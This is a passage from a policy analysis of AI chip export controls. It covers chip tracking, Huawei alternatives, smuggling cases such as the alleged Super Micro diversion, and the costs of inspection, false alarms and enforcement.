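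The RTX PRO 5500 departs further from the forecast. Chinese customers have ordered more than six million of these workstation cards, which a study limited to gaming cards would miss. IAPS recommended that BIS deny licence exceptions for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI jobs, but this wouldn't affect a card that needs no exception because its speed is below the export-control threshold.

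### What Tencent did with the H20

The best-known case of a large model trained on permitted chips is Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent released in November 2024. Gupta and colleagues examined the code Tencent published with it. The code used an Nvidia communication library, which ruled out AMD chips, and a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, which ruled out older products. It also enabled direct memory access over a fast data-centre network, with eight processors in each machine, which ruled out gaming cards.

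That left several data-centre chips, including the A100, H100 and H20. The code doesn't show which of these Tencent used, so the claim that it used H20s depends on its own description. That description is believable because Tencent had reported using restricted A100s for an earlier model and had no obvious policy of hiding such chips.

Gupta and colleagues credit the result to software. Hunyuan-Large is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into parts so that each token passes through only some of them. Tencent also used sharding, which splits a model into pieces held on different chips. It needed fewer pieces because the H20 has 96 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on the usual H100.

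They also describe the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, which is hard to reconcile with its TPP being 15% of the H100's. The lower figure is the right one for training, and it allows a rough estimate of what the substitution cost. Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about seven trillion tokens, so its training took about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At 40% of theoretical speed, finishing in 100 days would take 4,300 H20s or 640 H100s. The H20s would cost $52 million to $65 million and the H100s about $19 million.

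Tencent could easily afford the difference, so the case shows that a rich company can train a good model on slower chips by buying more of them, if the chips have plenty of memory and fast links. It doesn't show that the controls cost Chinese developers nothing, or that gaming cards would have worked. Gupta and colleagues also measured the model's quality against other freely available models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, not against the best private ones.

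Later cases are similar. DeepSeek reported training V3 in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. In 2025 Huawei reported training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of its own Ascend processors. These are all server chips with fast connections, and none of the three companies got its result from large numbers of cheap consumer cards.

The same caution applies to the $2.4 billion of "less-advanced chips" that Eastland says Nvidia sold to the region in the three months to October 2026. CBS News identifies them as licensed Hopper data-centre products, and Financial Express adds that Nvidia didn't say how much came from the H200. If the average price was $30,000, Nvidia sold about 80,000 chips. These sales are evidence that China wanted chips one generation old, which were less advanced only in comparison with Blackwell.

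### Training on distant machines

If chips in different cities could train one model together, a buyer wouldn't need to gather them in one large building. This is impractical with ordinary training because the chips exchange data every few seconds. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a hundred steps or more before the sites combine their changes, which greatly reduces the traffic between them.

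Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this approach in late 2024 to train a model called INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The chips spent 83% to 96% of their time computing, depending on how far apart they were. But the model had only ten billion parameters and took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to train, roughly a thirty-sixth as many as Hunyuan-Large.

Each site in that experiment also had eight H100s with fast links and enough memory for a full copy of the model. The method allows slower connections between sites, but still needs fast ones within each site. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 takes 10.7 terabytes of memory, so every site would need at least 336 RTX 5090s or 38 B300s. Training across distant sites is therefore realistic for a company with several medium-sized data centres, but a poor option for somebody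 with gaming cards in hundreds of offices.

China has reason to want many cheap chips to replace a few expensive ones. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, October 2024) judged that China was importing and making enough AI chips for the world's largest training cluster, but had scattered them, so its largest known clusters were a third the size of America's. It also reported that the big American developers were turning to training across several data centres because they couldn't get enough power in one place. China had fewer problems with electricity and buildings, so the extra power that cheap chips use is also less of an obstacle there.

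CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says China is reportedly already training models in several data centres at once. It also describes a national network, launched in 2022, that is meant to pool computing power much as a grid pools electricity. The comparison works well for running models, since any data centre with a copy can answer a question, but less well for training, because a thousand separate groups of chips are less useful than one group a thousand times as large.

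### Whether total computing power still decides

Supporters of the controls can accept that cheaper chips do useful work and still argue that the country with the most computing power will lead. CSIS forecast that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI processors and China 4.6 million. The gap in total speed would be even larger, because about 1.9 million of China's chips were expected to be H20s or a planned successor. In theory, 1.9 million H20s are only as fast as about 285,000 H100s.

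However, national totals don't determine what one company can do. CNA reports that several major Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which 10,000 H200s could perform in about two months at 40% of their theoretical speed. CSIS argues that the important question is whether China can bring enough chips together for at least one laboratory to match the Americans. It thought China could already match a cluster of 100,000 processors, but expected matching the largest clusters to become much harder by 2030 if a single leading model then needs millions of processors.

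That forecast depends on training runs continuing to grow. Better software could slow the growth, as Gupta and colleagues stress, but American developers can use the same software on faster chips. Companies also need computing power for work other than the final training run, including experiments that fail and answers for millions of users. A company that has to choose between those uses will try fewer ideas, even if it has enough chips for one very large run.

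Nvidia's sales are a rough measure, but they suggest that cheap chips are a long way from closing China's gap with the United States in total computing power. The $2.4 billion of licensed chips for China was about 2% of the company's $115.8 billion revenue in that quarter, according to CBS News. Even if Nvidia delivered all six million RTX PRO 5500s that Chinese customers ordered, they would cost about $68 billion, which is less than two months of its current sales. Cheap chips could still be enough for a company that wants to run a published model or adapt one for a narrow task, because it doesn't need to match what American companies spend.

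## Whether tracking would push buyers to Chinese chips

A company that only wants to run a published model doesn't have to buy an American chip. The Chinese company Huawei makes AI processors called Ascend and has offered them to buyers in Egypt, Southeast Asia and the Gulf. Opponents of mandatory tracking think it would help Huawei, because some buyers would switch from American chips that report their location to a Chinese chip that is cheaper and good enough. The United States would then lose both the sale and any chance of seeing where the hardware is, since BIS can't get a signed reply from a Huawei chip.

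For a given amount of work, a buyer should switch if:

price of American chips + cost of being tracked > price of Chinese chips + software changes + extra electricity

Tracking would cost a buyer about $13.50 on a $30,000 processor, plus whatever the buyer would pay to avoid being tracked. Because the dollar cost is so small, tracking would push buyers to Chinese chips only if they were already nearly indifferent between those and the tracked chips, or if they strongly disliked being tracked. Even those buyers could switch to Huawei only if it had chips to sell them.

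### Whether Huawei has chips to spare

Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, its main chip for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Even that number was likely to fall short of demand. The table compares Huawei's chips with two of Nvidia's, using the companies' published figures.

| Chip | On sale | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
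|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | About 12,500 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | About 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 (planned) | About 16,000 | 9,600 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,830 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | About 36,000 | 8,000 |

The 950PR has a lower TPP than the older 910C, which joins two pieces of silicon, but the 950PR handles a compressed 8-bit number format that makes running models cheaper. At a TPP of 8,000 per chip, Huawei's target for the year would equal the computing power of about 380,000 H100s. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* cites congressional data showing that Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies in the six months to May 2026. Many of those chips never reached their buyers, but if all had been as fast as an H200, they would have had more than twice the computing power of Huawei's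 target.

Shortages of usable chips and memory limit Huawei's output. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, lacks the most advanced lithography machines and gets far fewer usable chips from each wafer than its Taiwanese rival TSMC. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) explains that American export controls have cut Huawei off from the latest AI memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Huawei now designs its own memory, but it recently raised the price of the 950DT, a chip version with faster memory, by 60% and told customers that components were scarce.

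Chinese customers could probably buy all the AI chips Huawei makes. DeepSeek alone plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is plausible because Nvidia sells almost nothing to Chinese data centres, but it doesn't show how well Ascend would sell where buyers can freely choose Nvidia.

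While this shortage lasts, a foreign buyer who switches to Huawei does less damage to American aims than the argument implies. Each Ascend chip sold in Cairo or Kuala Lumpur is one that a Chinese developer can't use. Nvidia could probably find another customer for the chips the buyer turned down, because its chips are scarce too. The lasting loss would be that the US government couldn't check on the buyer's new hardware.

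The shortage may not last. SMIC wants to increase its most advanced production fivefold within two years. If it succeeded and Huawei's output grew in proportion, Huawei could make nearly four million chips a year, and exporting some of them would be much less of a sacrifice.

### What a Chinese chip costs to use

Huawei publishes no export prices, but its revenue forecast gives a rough ceiling on the average price. It expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026. If all of that came from 750,000 950PRs, each would sell for $16,000. The real average is probably lower because Huawei also sells other chips. At $16,000, a 950PR would offer half a unit of TPP per dollar, compared with about one for a Blackwell chip at $35,000. The 950PR would have to sell for under $8,000 to match the Blackwell chip.

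Electricity widens the gap. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 of its 910C chips draws about 560 kW, and an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips about 145 kW. The Huawei system is faster, at about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second against 180,000 trillion, but it uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Matching the speed of one Nvidia rack with Huawei equipment would take about 190 kW more, which at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $134,000 a year, or $670,000 over five years. Press reports at the time put the price of the Nvidia rack at about $3 million, so Huawei would have to charge roughly a fifth less for the same speed to make up for the electricity. It was charging more for the same speed, at about $8 million for the larger system, though its customers in China could not legally buy the Nvidia rack.

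Switching to Huawei chips also means adapting software written for Nvidia's programming tools. If that took ten engineers a year at $240,000 each, the work would add $1,200 per chip to an order of 2,000, but only $24 per chip to an order of 100,000. A buyer who only wants to run DeepSeek's V4 model would pay much less, because Huawei adapted its systems to V4 before the model's release.

A foreign buyer who can get either chip would usually find Nvidia's cheaper to use. But Beijing supports Huawei's export campaign, and if it were willing to subsidise a few thousand chips, it could easily make Huawei's cheaper for a customer it particularly wanted.

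### China's accusations against the H20

China is the clearest case of a government objecting to tracking in American chips. When its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 chip in July 2025, it cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal a user's location or be shut down remotely, according to CSIS. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors.

Nvidia's H20 sales fell to zero in one quarter, according to MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*, which says Beijing had blocked or discouraged purchases over security worries. It's hard to say how much the accusation contributed, because China also wanted to build up its own chip industry. Motives were similarly mixed with the H200 in 2026. Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* (2026) attributes delivery delays to customs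 disputes and to American demands for control over how buyers used the chips, while Chinese officials were also telling companies to buy domestic ones.

Chinese companies seem much less worried than their government about the security risks of Nvidia chips. More than a year after the summons, they ordered over six million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards.

Nvidia says the H20 had no tracking hardware either. Leaving such features out didn't prevent the accusation, although a real tracking feature would make the next accusation easier to believe. China has a chip industry to protect and would probably have found some reason to restrict Nvidia anyway. Most other countries have no such industry, so China's behaviour is a poor guide to how they would react.

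### What buyers elsewhere have done

Huawei's exports are very small so far. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) describes an August 2026 offer of 2,008 chips to the Egyptian government, 1,408 for training models and 600 for running them. Huawei had spent more than a year looking for foreign customers, including in the Gulf, without a confirmed sale. The full order would be about as powerful as 450 B200s if every chip came from the 950 series. Even so, the US State Department tried to organise a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

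Malaysia could be a bigger success for Huawei. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* reports that the government was leaning towards the 910C for a national AI system with a budget of about $494 million. In November 2026, Washington offered $50 million in support for the same project, which might now include American companies. Malaysia says it will still decide what to buy, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*.

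Malaysia wants to keep classified and personal data out of reach of foreign laws. A government with that worry might well dislike a chip that reports to an American company. But Huawei made its offer to Egypt, and Malaysia began considering the 910C, before Nvidia required any foreign cloud company to use its location software. Congress hadn't passed a tracking law either. Tracking is therefore unlikely to have been the main reason for either government's interest. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests a broader motive, which is that American chip policy changes so often that other countries have good reason not to depend on it.

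Switching to Huawei chips wouldn't free a buyer from American law. The Trump administration warned in 2025 that using Huawei's 910C chip anywhere in the world could break US export rules. A Malaysian cloud company that switched to avoid a location check might have to explain to its American customers and banks why it was using the 910C.

For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin said the company would gladly adopt Nvidia's location software if that helped customers get approval for chips, but he complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. This is one seller's view of what bothers buyers, and he has a reason to sound cooperative because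 his company needs Nvidia's goodwill.

Nvidia doesn't seem very afraid of losing customers in the region. It makes cloud companies there enrol in its tracking programme to become official partners, and it has reportedly removed half of the Asian companies on its list of pre-approved buyers, according to Tom's Hardware. It also told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to customers outside China. That matters in Malaysia, where people in the industry estimate that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

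Operators with many Chinese customers are the most likely to turn to Huawei, but the November 2026 limit on selling computing power to Chinese companies gives them a stronger reason to switch than a location check does. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect the new rules to shift Malaysian demand towards American cloud companies. One analyst thinks some cloud providers may also start buying from several chip suppliers, which could help either Huawei or AMD.

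CSIS argues more broadly that tracking could make customers trust American chipmakers less. It compares chips with tracking to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because its software gives the United States some control over it. The comparison fits an off-switch better than a location check. CSIS also expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit by offering chips without American conditions. But none of those countries has a company that sells anything close to a Blackwell chip in large numbers, so for now a buyer who wants the fastest hardware has few other suppliers to choose from.

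### Tracking as a way to sell more

The sponsors of the Chip Security Act expected tracking to increase exports, because BIS could approve honest buyers in countries it otherwise distrusts.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* turns this idea into a rule. The proposal would cut the AI Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance of about 1,700 H100s a year to 200 in places with a high risk of smuggling, but keep the limit at 1,700 for chips with certified security features, such as a timing check. A buyer in Malaysia could then import eight and a half times as many tracked chips as untracked ones, and chipmakers would have a good reason to develop better security. The proposal would not extend these terms to China or Russia, because a government might defeat the features.

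The US has eased export rules in return for security measures before. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from many export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high enough standard, and the large American cloud companies now advertise services that qualify. A closer precedent came in November 2025, when the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Together that is about 35 times as many chips as Huawei offered Egypt, and each is several times as fast. The approvals show that wealthy buyers will accept substantial oversight to get Nvidia's best hardware. But diplomacy and promises of investment in the United States also played a part, so the approvals don't show that a location check alone would have been enough.

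Recent policy has mostly not loosened export rules in return for tracking. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made one kind of approval depend on proof that chips had stayed in the declared country, but BIS never enforced it. Under the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian company needs a licence even if all its chips report their location. Later that month, Nvidia made its location software compulsory for foreign neoclouds, so these companies became subject to tracking and tighter export rules at almost the same time.

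BIS could still make up for lost customers by offering faster licences to companies that accept tracking, and it wouldn't take many approvals. If American companies sold 50,000 chips a year in the five countries and tracking drove away 4% of that business, BIS would have to allow the sale of only 2,000 additional chips to offset the loss.

### Gaming cards, small modules and microcontrollers

Owners of gaming cards have little to gain from proving where the cards are, and some would resent having to. In 1999 Intel gave its Pentium III processor a serial number that software could read. Privacy groups called for a boycott, and Intel dropped the feature from its next generation of chips. But a gamer who refused to buy a tracked RTX 5090 probably wouldn't buy a Chinese card, because those are slower and run fewer games well. The obvious alternative would be an RTX 5080, which even the widest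 version of the Chip Security Act didn't cover.

Makers of robots and cameras have more Chinese alternatives. The Chinese chip designer Rockchip sells a processor, the RK3588, that other companies put on small computer boards. It is much slower at AI work than Nvidia's cheapest Jetson Orin module, but fast enough to recognise people or cars in a video. Thin margins also make these buyers sensitive to small costs. If a manufacturer earns $20 on each camera, a $2 security part would take a tenth of its profit. The work of moving software from a Jetson to another module would keep some customers with Nvidia, but a company designing a new product could choose the Chinese part from the start.

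Ordinary microcontrollers are the easiest chips to replace with Chinese ones. GigaDevice, a Chinese company, makes some that fit the same place on a circuit board as popular models from the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics, and a device manufacturer can often switch with only small software changes. Chinese factories can also produce microcontrollers in very large numbers, because they don't need the advanced equipment or memory that Huawei is short of. If only Western microcontrollers carried a tracking feature, their makers would probably lose sales quickly, and Russian drone factories could buy Chinese ones instead.

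## What tracking changes for smugglers and enforcement

Many Chinese buyers still prefer Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and some pay smugglers to get them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in as much computing power as 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Tracking could reduce this trade by making it less profitable, or by helping officials detect it early enough to stop the next shipment.

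### How much gets through

Epoch AI estimated the volume of smuggling in two ways. For the first, it added up the cases alleged in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents (multiples of one H100's computing power). It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected schemes, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and got a median estimate of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, and got a median of about 700,000.

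The two results are close, but both depend heavily on journalism and guesswork. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged computing power. One involves servers made by the American company Super Micro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, but nobody has proved that the other 50,000 are in China.

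Customs figures provide a rough check for smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes, but a gap of $3.2 billion is hard to explain that way.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, found far fewer chips because it counted only those named in documents. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as part of larger contracts. Trade records showed another 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, over three years. Smuggling therefore seems to include a few enormous schemes and many small ones, and a method that exposes the enormous schemes may miss the small ones.

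### The Super Micro case

The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the largest case so far. Prosecutors allege that Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager named Ruei-Tsang Chang and a broker named Ting-Wei Sun used a Southeast Asian company as a front to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They say a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China, and that at least $510 million worth went there in a few weeks in April and May 2025.

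When Super Micro's compliance staff came to look for the servers in August 2025, they allegedly saw thousands of non-working replicas. The group later reused some of these for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Chang was still a fugitive that month, Tom's Hardware reported in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Prosecutors did not charge the company itself.

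Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found that smugglers were already copying serial numbers onto other servers before inspections.

A location check would have exposed the replicas, because a box with the right sticker doesn't hold a real chip's secret key. It would not have stopped the first shipments, because the servers left for China before anyone had to switch them on, and a new customer can reasonably take weeks to install its equipment. The front company bought about $100 million of servers a month on average. If Super Micro had refused further orders once the first batch had gone three months without responding to a check, the scheme might have moved around $300 million of servers instead of up to $2.5 billion.

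Smugglers would probably respond by using more front companies and placing fewer orders through each. That seems cheap, but a new company that places a huge order attracts attention. One broker's $120 million order led Nvidia to send staff to check the installation, according to Epoch AI. Tracking would therefore push smugglers towards smaller orders, which take more work for each chip delivered.

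### The smuggler's profit

A smuggler's expected profit on one chip is:

expected profit = resale premium − transport and bribes − (chance of losing the chip × loss)

The resale premium is the price in China minus the price the smuggler paid. If officials seize the chip, the smuggler loses the purchase money and the premium it would have earned, which together equal the full resale price. Setting the expected profit to zero gives the chance of loss at which the trade stops paying:

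break-even chance = (resale premium − transport and bribes) ÷ loss

Epoch AI lists two deals with both purchase and resale prices. In one, about 2,000 H100-class chips bought for $50 million sold for $103 million. In the other, 4,800 chips bought for $180 million sold for $230 million. Premiums for gaming cards are harder to establish. In *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, the Financial Times found RTX 5090s advertised openly on Chinese social media in 2025, alongside H100s and H200s. The table assumes a 25% markup on the card's November 2026 American price. It also assumes transport and bribes of $2,000 per data-centre chip and $100 per card, and a 5% chance of losing the goods today.

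| | H100-class chip, larger markup | H100-class chip, smaller markup | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $25,000 | $37,500 | $6,600 |
| Resale price | $51,500 | $47,900 | $8,250 |
| Resale premium | $26,500 | $10,400 | $1,650 |
| Expected profit at a 5% chance of loss | $21,900 | $6,000 | $1,100 |
| Break-even chance of loss | 48% | 18% | 19% |

On these assumptions, the chance of losing a chip would have to rise more than ninefold to remove the profit from the first deal, and about fourfold for the other two. If transport and bribes cost little, the break-even chance of loss depends almost entirely on the markup. It is about 50% for a chip that sells for twice its purchase price, whether the chip costs $2,000 or $30,000. At the same markup, officials would have to catch about the same share of gaming cards as of data-centre chips to make smuggling unprofitable, but each card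 they caught would be worth much less.

Epoch AI assumes that a quarter of smuggling is discovered. That share differs from the chance of loss in this formula because an investigation may expose a scheme a year after the customer has paid for the chips and installed them. The smuggler then risks prosecution but has already made the money.

Prosecution can matter more than the lost goods. If capture also brought a fine of twice the resale price, the loss would triple, and the chance of capture at which the first deal breaks even would fall from 48% to 16%. Conspiring to break the export-control law carries up to 20 years in prison, which is hard to put into dollars but must deter some people. It is a much weaker deterrent for people beyond the reach of American courts, and reselling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China.

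The person who risks prison may also be using someone else's money. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in 2025 to a scheme involving $160 million of H100s and H200s. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that more than $50 million of the funding came from companies and individuals with ties to China. Officials said they prevented about $100 million of the chips from leaving. Hsu's backers would have borne much of the loss from a seizure.

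Tracking could also lower the price of smuggled chips. Suppose buyers in China paid 30% less for a tracked chip because they had to keep it offline and do without some software support. The first deal's break-even chance would fall from 48% to 25%, and the second deal would lose money even if nobody was caught. A discount that large is unlikely if a firewall is enough to block the location check. But few people would pay $50,000 for a chip that stopped working when it couldn't renew its licence.

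More legal supply can also lower the price of smuggled chips. Epoch AI notes that demand for them seemed to fall when the US lifted its ban on the H20 in July 2025. This is only one episode, but it suggests that licensing decisions can affect smugglers' profits as much as any feature on the chip.

### Finding missing chips by sampling

Inspectors don't have to check every chip to discover that many are missing. If they choose chips at random from a complete list, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

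chance = 1 − (1 − share missing)<sup>number checked</sup>

If 5% of a site's chips are missing and inspectors check 60 at random, each check has a 95% chance of finding the chip in place. The chance that all 60 chips are in place is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or just under 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Sixty checks work as well for a site with 100,000 chips as for one with 5,000.

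According to the indictment in the Super Micro case, the servers shown to inspectors were replicas, so properly testing just one would probably have helped more than checking a larger sample with the same weak test. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using serial numbers only for screening, then using a powered-on chip's secret key to verify its identity.

Smuggling is harder to detect through spot checks when a smaller share of chips has been smuggled. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) considers a case in which 10,000 of a million exported controlled chips have been smuggled. Inspectors would need to check 229 chips to have a 90% chance of finding at least one that was smuggled, or about 460 a year if they repeated the exercise every six months. If only 500 chips had been smuggled, they would need about 4,600 checks per round for the same chance.

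Inspectors would need much larger samples for gaming cards because there are so many of them. About 23,600 RTX 5090s match the theoretical speed of 10,000 H100s. If that many were missing from a population of 50 million, inspectors would need almost 4,900 checks to have a 90% chance of finding one, about 21 times as many as for the H100s. They would also need a register of 50 million owners, which doesn't exist.

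### False alarms

A location check can test every connected chip each month, but even a good check will sometimes flag a chip that is where it should be. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of chips a month, it will produce 1,000 false alarms a month from a million data-centre chips and 50,000 from 50 million gaming cards.

BIS made about 1,000 end-use checks in all of 2021, according to CNAS. These are visits to confirm who has an exported product and what they are doing with it. The data-centre scheme would produce about 1,000 false alarms every month, and the gaming-card scheme would produce 50 times as many.

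Most alarms wouldn't need a visit. The table shows the staff required if each alarm took four hours of emails, calls and record checks, and what that staff would cost at CBO's figure of $240,000 a year per BIS employee.

| | 1 million data-centre chips | 50 million gaming cards |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a month | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Full-time staff | 25 | 1,250 |
| Annual cost | $6 million | $300 million |
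| Time per case with ten staff | 1.6 hours | Under 2 minutes |

The $300 million is two-thirds of BIS's requested budget for fiscal year 2027. The ten staff that CBO expects under the Chip Security Act would also have other duties.

The gaming-card alarms would also be less reliable. If smugglers had taken 2,000 chips of each kind and the check flagged them all, about two-thirds of the data-centre alarms would be real, but only one in 26 of the gaming-card alarms. An official who closed 25 innocent cases for every real one might reasonably start to review them less carefully.

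The 0.1% false-alarm rate is optimistic for gaming cards, which are often switched off. Data centre chips sit idle too, and CSIS points out that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. But false alarms from data centres tend to come in groups. One firewall change could stop 500 chips from reporting, and one call to the operator could clear them all, whereas checking 500 silent gaming cards might mean contacting 500 owners.

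*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a general model of regulation. In the model, a company does something harmful, the regulator detects it, and the company may then change its methods, so the regulator has to detect it again. A smuggler who replaces an exposed shell company with a new one behaves much like this. Below a certain level of investment, more monitoring can add to the regulator's workload without reducing the harm. If there are too few people to review the alarms, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

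### Other ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald rate several methods by how reliably each would detect a violation. Their ratings are judgements rather than test results, and they cover controlled chips, which are mostly in data centres. The table's other columns apply the same reasoning to cheaper chips.

| Method | Rating | Data-centre chips | Gaming cards | Small AI modules | Microcontrollers |
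|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location verification | High | Good once the chips are running | Poor; too many innocent silences | Poor; often offline | Usually impossible |
| On-site inspection | High | Good for risky sites | Only for bulk buyers | Dealers' warehouses | Dealers' warehouses |
| Random return request | High | Practical | Only for bulk buyers | Hard once inside a product | Impractical |
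| Customer check before sale | Medium | Good for large orders | Good for bulk orders only | Useful for dealers | Useful for dealers |
| Maker and shipping records | Low | Useful alongside a count of chips | End at the shop | Help trace a recovered module | Help trace a recovered part |

For data-centre chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest running the timing check first and sending people only when something looks wrong. Before a visit, an auditor could make a video call and ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, since an operator could otherwise play a recording or an AI-generated feed.

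CNAS estimates that return requests would cost about $200 for each chip sent in, and about $11 million a year for a whole programme. Nearly all of the $11 million would pay for permanent staff in 30 offices, so raising the number of inspections from 500 to 5,000 a year would add less than $1 million. CNAS also suggests exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer to spare small owners, but a smuggler could then buy eight at a time.

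Customer checks are the only method in the table that can stop a sale. They work badly when the seller's own staff help to forge the documents, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. But some facts are hard to forge. According to the indictment, the front company couldn't have stored or used the servers it was buying. Epoch AI estimates that they contained about 80,000 chips, which would need about 120 megawatts at 1.5 kW per chip, including the rest of the server. Asking for the company's electricity contract might have raised doubts much earlier. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

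Records have a low rating because smugglers can forge them and chips pass through many companies. A few large distributors supply a much bigger network of resellers, and the chipmaker generally isn't liable for what a reseller does unless it knew the chips would be diverted. But records can expose discrepancies. The suspicion about Megaspeed's 50,000 chips came from comparing what the company had imported with what Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites.

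Like nuclear inspections, all of these methods can miss whatever isn't on somebody's list. Avellar and Grunewald recall that in the 1980s, international inspectors concentrated on facilities that Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme. Location checks would likewise miss the hundreds of thousands of chips that may already be in China, because their holders won't voluntarily install new tracking software.

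Ordinary detective work is still the best way to catch chips in transit. In May 2025, an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia labels with labels for a made-up brand, and officers seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day (Covering Katy News, *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*).

### When enforcement costs outgrow the budget

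A system that works today may fail as chips get cheaper. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, models actors who compare the value of a dangerous AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. At first only a few find it worthwhile. As hardware and software improve, the cost falls and more actors want the capability than the authorities will tolerate. Officials have to watch or stop everyone beyond that limit, and the work may eventually exceed what they can sustain.

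Sytsma finds that the controls fail only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Judging by the steps of the model, the conditions are that the cost keeps falling, demand outgrows the access that the authorities will accept, and the enforcement burden outgrows their capacity. Governments can choose how much access to accept and how efficiently to enforce against the rest. Export controls can slow the fall in cost but probably can't stop it.

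The result depends heavily on how enforcement costs grow. Suppose 100 actors need watching today, the number rises 25% a year, and officials can spend $100 million a year. Inspectors at $500,000 per actor would let them watch 200 actors, enough for about three years. A system with a fixed cost of $40 million plus $50,000 per actor would let them watch 1,200, enough for about 11 years. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Sytsma favours methods whose cost grows slowly as actors multiply.

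One landmark server can time the responses of many chips, so the server costs of location checks may barely rise as more chips are tracked. But false alarms have to be investigated, and the number of cases grows with every new owner. The checks therefore scale well for data centres, where one operator answers for thousands of chips, but badly for consumer products, whose chips are spread across many owners. Comparing national trade statistics costs about the same however many smugglers there are, but it doesn't show which company to investigate.

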